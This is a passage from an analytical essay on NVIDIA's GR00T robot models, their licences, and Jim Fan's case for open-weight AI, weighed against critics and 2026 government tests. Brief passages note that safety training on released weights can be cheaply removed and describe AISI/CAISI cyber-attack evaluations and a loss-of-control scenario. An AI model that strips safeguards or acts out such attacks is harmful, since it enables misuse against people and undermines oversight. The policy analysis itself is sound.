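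The licence was the main limit on N1's openness. In *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, park10 asked whether a company could build GR00T into industrial robots and was told it could not. According to the reply, restrictions on the pre-training data limited the weights to research use, which was "a data issue, not a license choice". Companies could not buy an exception.

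NVIDIA's own descriptions were less clear. NVIDIA promises "permissive licenses" on its project page, *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*, and lists start-ups and companies among the intended users in the model card, *GR00T N1 2B* (2025). A research team fine-tuning N1 asked in *Clarification on GR00T License* whether it could even share its methods and results with a business partner.

N1's release was more open about data and training code than DeepSeek's release of R1, which made it more useful to a university lab that wanted to study how the model worked. But it was much more restrictive about use. Anyone could sell a product based on R1 from the first day, so R1 was more useful to a business.

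Fan advised developers to open source as much as they can, and other people's data licences limit what they can do. But NVIDIA chose which data to train on, so it was partly responsible for the restriction. DeepSeek has not published a full list of R1's data sources, so outsiders cannot check whether similar restrictions would apply to R1.

### Later versions

NVIDIA clarified the licence terms before it loosened them. It first described N1.5, the next version, as ready for commercial use, then corrected the model card to allow only non-commercial use. The card had linked to a non-commercial licence all along. That licence lets outsiders use the model for research and evaluation, while NVIDIA keeps the right to use it commercially. The restriction continued with N1.6. NVIDIA's *GR00T H*, a surgical model based on that version, is for research and development only.

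N1.7 removed the restriction. NVIDIA said in its early access announcement that the new licence allowed firms to use the model in production. It also published the weights and code. The new licence brought GR00T much closer to R1 on licensing, the item on the seven-part list where N1 had been weakest.

NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin. The model predicts both what the robot's cameras will see next and how the robot should move, so it can learn more directly from ordinary video. According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), NVIDIA trained it on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of the human video, a little under a quarter of the total training data.

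The model needs very few demonstrations to learn a task. In NVIDIA's tests on 50 new tasks, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time with no demonstrations, 71 per cent with one per task and 95 per cent with five. In *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA described the result without demonstrations more favourably, saying the model had completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once.

On 18 November, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that NVIDIA planned to release GR00T 2's weights and code in December. NVIDIA had not announced a licence at that point. It again described the model as open on 1 December, but had apparently not released the weights as of 5 December. Until it does, outsiders have access to less of GR00T 2 than they had of N1 on the day it launched.

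### Fan on openness in robotics

When N1 came out, Fan presented it as part of a mission to democratize "physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the real world, and stressed its small size. In a talk at a Sequoia Capital event that May, he called N1 fully open source and said later models in the series would be open too. N1 did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, since its weights were for research only. The later models released so far have been open, and GR00T 2 is still pending.

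Fan's emphasis on size fits a view he expressed in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. He wrote that ease of deployment was becoming more important than sheer size for open models. Meta had designed Scout, the smaller of the two models it released, to run on a single data-centre chip. The full R1 illustrates his point, since DeepSeek's instructions assume 16 such chips. A lab can fine-tune most of N1 on one workstation graphics card. GR00T 2 can reportedly learn a new task from five demonstrations in about 30 minutes on a single RTX 5090, a card sold to gamers. If openness is supposed to empower people, the hardware a model needs matters as much as its licence.

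At CoRL in November 2026, Fan argued that robotics research was no longer an elite sport, according to 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026). He opened by joking that winter was coming for robotics researchers, because general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now control robots directly, and ended by announcing that summer was here. He argued that the leading language models had made it easier to start in robotics and had raised the limit on what robots could do.

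In one demonstration, Fan used Astra to work out how to sort rubbish and to guide GR00T 2, which moved the robot. Astra is a closed model, as GPT-4 was when Voyager depended on it, yet Fan credited models of this kind with opening up the field. This weakens the link between openness and access, since a paid service can evidently give many more people a capability without anyone publishing how it works. But Astra's users depend on OpenAI's prices and rules, the kind of control Fan objected to in January 2025.

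### NVIDIA's commercial interest

Critics have reason to doubt Fan's enthusiasm, because NVIDIA sells the chips that AI models run on, and every free model that people adopt can increase demand for its products. GR00T fits this pattern. The N1 model card lists five kinds of supported hardware, all made by NVIDIA, and GR00T 2 has a faster version for Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. NVIDIA's $26 billion investment in open models could also increase demand for its products.

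In January 2025, however, investors feared that R1 would reduce demand for NVIDIA's chips. On 27 January the company's shares fell by about 17 per cent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any US company until then.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, responded in February that investors had wrongly assumed nearly all the computation went into a model's initial training. Reasoning models also need a great deal of it for further training and each time they work through a problem. He told investors that a reasoning model could need 100 times as much computation per task as one that answered immediately, and he praised DeepSeek for making such a model open.

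Huang's explanation was self-serving, but later events were consistent with it. NVIDIA's market value passed $4 trillion that July and $5 trillion in October. Demand for chips had many causes, so this does not prove that open models helped, but it shows that R1 did not do the damage investors had feared.

Fan praised V3 in December and R1 a week before the shares fell. He may have expected open models to help NVIDIA in the long run, or he may not have been thinking about its sales at all. Voyager suggests his interest in openness goes beyond selling chips, since people could run it without buying NVIDIA hardware.

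A motive does not settle whether a claim is true, and people can check N1's licence and download its weights whatever Fan stands to gain. NVIDIA's interest matters more when he asks people to trust his judgement, as when he predicts that open release will benefit everyone. That interest also helps explain why the company gives away robot models but not CUDA, the proprietary software that ties much AI work to its chips. This resembles the practice Rikap criticises, in which large technology companies publish some pieces and keep the most valuable ones.

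Adoption by independent users would be better evidence of benefit than statements from Fan or NVIDIA. Docca reported that Foxconn was applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, that Siemens was evaluating it and that Nexuni was testing it for handling laundry. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) also names the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington among the partners using NVIDIA's new robotics tools. But these organisations were working with NVIDIA before it released GR00T 2's weights, so their involvement shows that the model is useful without showing that openness made the difference. Foxconn also builds servers for NVIDIA, so it is not a disinterested user.

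The earlier versions provide better evidence. 智东西 reported that the German company Sereact had used GR00T in training its own model for handling returned goods, and that the Chinese robot maker AgiBot was using the GR00T N models to develop industrial skills. NVIDIA and Hugging Face have also been adding N1.7 to LeRobot, a free robotics library, so that developers can use it alongside other models. These examples don't show how much time or money GR00T saved.

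The benefit went both ways for AgiBot, whose published robot recordings supplied 60 per cent of the real-robot hours in N1's training. N1 also used a language model from Hugging Face, an image encoder from Google and a video generator from Alibaba, all open-weight. For N1.7, NVIDIA switched to a vision-language model based on the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Fan's team could build GR00T as it did because other developers, several of them Chinese, had already released their work.

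## Fan's case for democratized AI and the objections to it

On 24 January 2025, four days after crediting DeepSeek with keeping OpenAI's mission alive, Fan argued more broadly on X that the future of AI would be democratization. He wrote that every "internet rando" would run o1 and its distant successors on a "toaster laptop", and contrasted this with "canned genies" controlled by a "safety panel". The genies are closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and on its own terms. Fan did not say who sat on the panel, which could be a company's safety committee or a government regulator.

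He cited R1's results as evidence, writing that DeepSeek had just topped Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. This slightly overstated R1's position, since the site ranked it third overall and joint first only after adjusting for the style of the answers.

The post contains four claims:

1. Nobody can contain open science, so the 2024 proposals to limit open models by computing power were "Silicon Valley hubris".
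2. Everyone will run o1 and its successors at home.
3. DeepSeek cut the cost of a unit of intelligence tenfold, so the computers developers already have will produce AI ten times more powerful.
4. People should stop "fearmongering" and open source as much as they can.

### Compute limits, and who still publishes weights

Fan did not name the proposals he had in mind. The best known was SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required their developers to guard against catastrophic harm, and many people who worked on open models feared being held liable for what others did with their weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, went further in a report for the US State Department. It proposed outlawing the training of models above some level of computing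 power, and said the government should urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models.

R1 is only a partial test of these ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the May 2025 version took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a twenty-fifth of the threshold in California's SB 1047, so the bill would not have covered it. Fan can fairly say that a compute limit may miss a model close to the frontier, but R1 is not evidence that the limit would have failed on the much larger models it was meant for. His point about geography is stronger, because an American ban on publishing weights would have had little effect on a company in Hangzhou.

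Fan's claim that "open science has no boundary" is truer of methods than of models. Other groups reproduced the basic R1 method within days because DeepSeek had described it. Model weights, however, become public only if someone pays for the training and then chooses to release them.

Several companies still publish the weights of their best models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and it was the strongest open model a month later, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Z.ai, also publish theirs. Amazon released the leading American open model, Ergo, on 1 December. Other companies have pulled back. Meta did more than any other large American company to popularise open weights, but Epoch AI lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an online service.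 Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is listed the same way, although Alibaba gives away smaller models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed.

Open release therefore depends on a fairly small group of companies, and their money could run out. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he expected Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising funds first, perhaps before the end of the year. Governments could also restrict open release. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

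Fan could reply that it takes only one willing developer, and that when Meta stepped back others took its place. Some developers may not be companies. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Commercial developers disclose less; none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Models that people have already downloaded will stay in circulation regardless, but releasing the next generation openly is a business decision, and sometimes a political one.

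### What people can run at home

Fan's forecast depends on two gaps, one between open and closed models and the other between the best open models and those that fit on a home computer.

Estimates of the first gap vary with the method. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a combined index to when the open model's weights were released. For R1 the gap was 130 days, counted from OpenAI's release of its first o1 models on 12 September 2024. On this index, R1 had therefore caught up with the early o1, but not necessarily with the finished version released that December. Government testers have also estimated the gap. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models across a range of abilities, while AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked at hacking skills,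 as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
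| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |

These figures probably overstate open models' abilities a little. Lambert thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with the same scores, in ways benchmarks don't measure. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Still, open models have become far more useful since Fan's post. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming jobs that had made Anthropic rich.

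The best open model is still too large for a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes.

Smaller models come much closer to what Fan described. Epoch AI scores Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's online version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, at 144.9. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2, and o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a week after Fan's post, scored 141.6. The margins of error overlap, so the three are best treated as roughly equal. At four bits each, 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. About a year after Fan's post, a good laptop could run a model comparable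 to the ones he was excited about.

OpenAI's o3 had already passed Qwen 3.5 Flash's score in April 2025, so the laptop owner was at least ten months behind the best closed models. Fan was right about o1, and he may turn out to be right about "o8" and "o9" if he meant that each generation eventually reaches home computers. But by then, people with better hardware will be using later models.

The OpenAI researcher who posts as roon made a related objection within about a day of Fan's post. According to roon, free weights distribute power "to the compute rich" rather than to all of humanity. Someone with a laptop can run one copy of a model slowly, while a company with data centres can run a million copies and let each reason for longer. If everyone has the same model, whoever has the most chips gets the most out of it, and roon concluded that cheaper, more widely available models make owning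 computing power more important.

This is hard to answer as an argument about relative power. But Fan's word "democratization" can also mean that people can do things they could not do before, and in that sense he has a reply. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. Amazon's ability to run more copies takes nothing away from them. People without chips can also rent them from competing hosts, which puts some pressure on prices. The investor Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open model cost only about 15 per cent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but that the cheapest, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, cost roughly 90 per cent less.

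### Ten times cheaper, ten times more powerful

Fan called the step from a tenfold cost cut to AI ten times more powerful "simple math". The mathematics of training does not work that way. Researchers usually track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and loss falls slowly as computing power grows. A simple power law illustrates this:

loss = constant × compute^−0.05

The exponent is close to one that OpenAI researchers measured in 2020. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. After a tenfold cut in training costs, however, ten training runs at the old level would cost as much as one did before.

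An 11 per cent fall in loss can still matter a great deal, because modest improvements in prediction have often come with large gains in what models can do. AI power has no agreed unit, so no one can say whether a model is ten times stronger. Fan may therefore have been right that a big improvement was coming, but he could not calculate its size by multiplication.

The tenfold cut may not have been as surprising as he thought. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued a few days later that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than the leading American models, which were by then about a year old, by a margin equivalent to about a twofold difference in cost. Together, these two factors meant that a model that cost an eighth as much to train would have been on trend. Amodei was defending his company's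 position and arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but his reasoning holds if the fourfold estimate is about right.

### From forecast to recommendation

Fan wrote that the spread of AI was a tide of history that people should surf on, not swim against. This combines a forecast with a recommendation. If powerful open models are coming whatever anyone does, one more release changes little, so their inevitability is no particular reason for a developer to publish. A developer whose release would change something has to ask whether the change is for the better.

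The forecast also fits badly with his call to end "fearmongering". In the same post he wrote that cheaper training had compressed the AI timeline. If so, people have less time to prepare for powerful AI, and warnings about it become more urgent. Fan may have meant only loose talk about superintelligence, which he called an "urban myth", and not careful work on safety, but he did not draw that distinction.

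Mowshowitz had set out the case against releasing weights in *On DeepSeek’s r1*. He first argued that a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have copied. He then argued that no known safety training survives release, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train it away. They can also cheaply add abilities. Turning V3 into R1 cost a few million dollars by his estimate, so a developer that publishes a base model in effect also publishes the reasoning model that others can make from it.

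Mowshowitz's last and most far-reaching objection was that humans could lose control of the future without anyone wanting it. He expected people and companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems once these became capable enough, because those who didn't would lose to those who did. He argued that decentralizing power, which empowers humans while they are the most capable actors, would empower AIs once they surpassed people. He did not think R1 had reached that point, and guessed that society would probably muddle through the misuse it made possible.

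The point about permanence is true, and the one about safeguards has held up well. Perplexity removed R1's political refusals within weeks, and the technique works equally well on refusals that protect people. The argument about losing control is much more speculative, since it assumes AI systems that outperform humans at running companies and much else. It also applies to closed models, because their owners compete too. Openness would make the loss of control harder to stop, because a government can regulate five companies much more easily than everyone who has a copy.

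In an interview published as VinFuture Prize's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its risks, warned that cheaper and more available systems make misuse easier. He also warned that DeepSeek's rise could push the AI superpowers to overlook safety as they race. In an early sign of this, Sam Altman responded to R1 by saying that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

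A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, draws the opposite lesson from a close race. It argues that the more evenly two powers are matched in a dangerous military technology, the more sense it makes for them to agree to a truce. That is a good argument about what governments should do, but Bengio was worried about what companies and governments actually do under pressure. In any case, his concern is mostly about DeepSeek's success, since a closed R1 with the same scores would also have alarmed OpenAI, though it would have helped fewer rivals catch up.

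### Evidence since R1

The best case for open weights is that outsiders can inspect a model without asking its developer, that universities and small companies can do research they could not otherwise afford, and that no single company decides who may use AI. This case does not depend on Fan's appeal to the tide of history. R1 supports the first two points, since researchers in Singapore found a flaw in its training method and many groups have built on its weights.

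In July 2026, 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Palantir, made much the same case to Washington in an open letter defending open weights (Lichtenberg, 2026). NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, whose company profits when more people run models, shared the letter in his first post on X. According to TweakTown, he argued that relying on a single model would create a single point of failure and leave the world more vulnerable. TweakTown reported that OpenAI had not signed, but PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* lists it among the signatories.

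Some practical evidence supports the claim that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thought this overstated. He pointed out that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

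Government testing in 2026 supports both the claim that open models are progressing and the worry about that progress. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that on 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI also warned that people can easily bypass the safeguards on open models, since nobody controls access, and that defenders now have less time to prepare.

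The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and found it well below the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. They did not find that it could do the same to a well-defended target.

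Developers differ in how much they do to prevent misuse before release. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's safeguards weaker than those of American models in some areas, but possibly more robust than those of other Chinese open models against attempts to bypass or hijack them. Oversight is also uneven. The Next Web noted that a voluntary White House scheme reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones.

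The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, says open weights have benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also raises the same concerns as Mowshowitz about permanence and safeguards, and warns that misuse is harder to prevent or trace outside a monitored service.

This evidence does not support a general ban on open models, because most of their uses are harmless and the worst that testers have found so far is limited. It also does not support "as much as you can" as a rule for every model. The lag of a few months between closed and open models frustrates Fan's internet rando, but it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without supervision. If the lag shrinks, as Fan wanted, defenders have less time. A developer could reasonably publish a robot controller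 or a mathematics model immediately and hold back a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks.

Fan has since continued the theme of democratization in robotics, but by November 2026 he was giving much of the credit to closed models, which he had described as canned genies in his earlier post.
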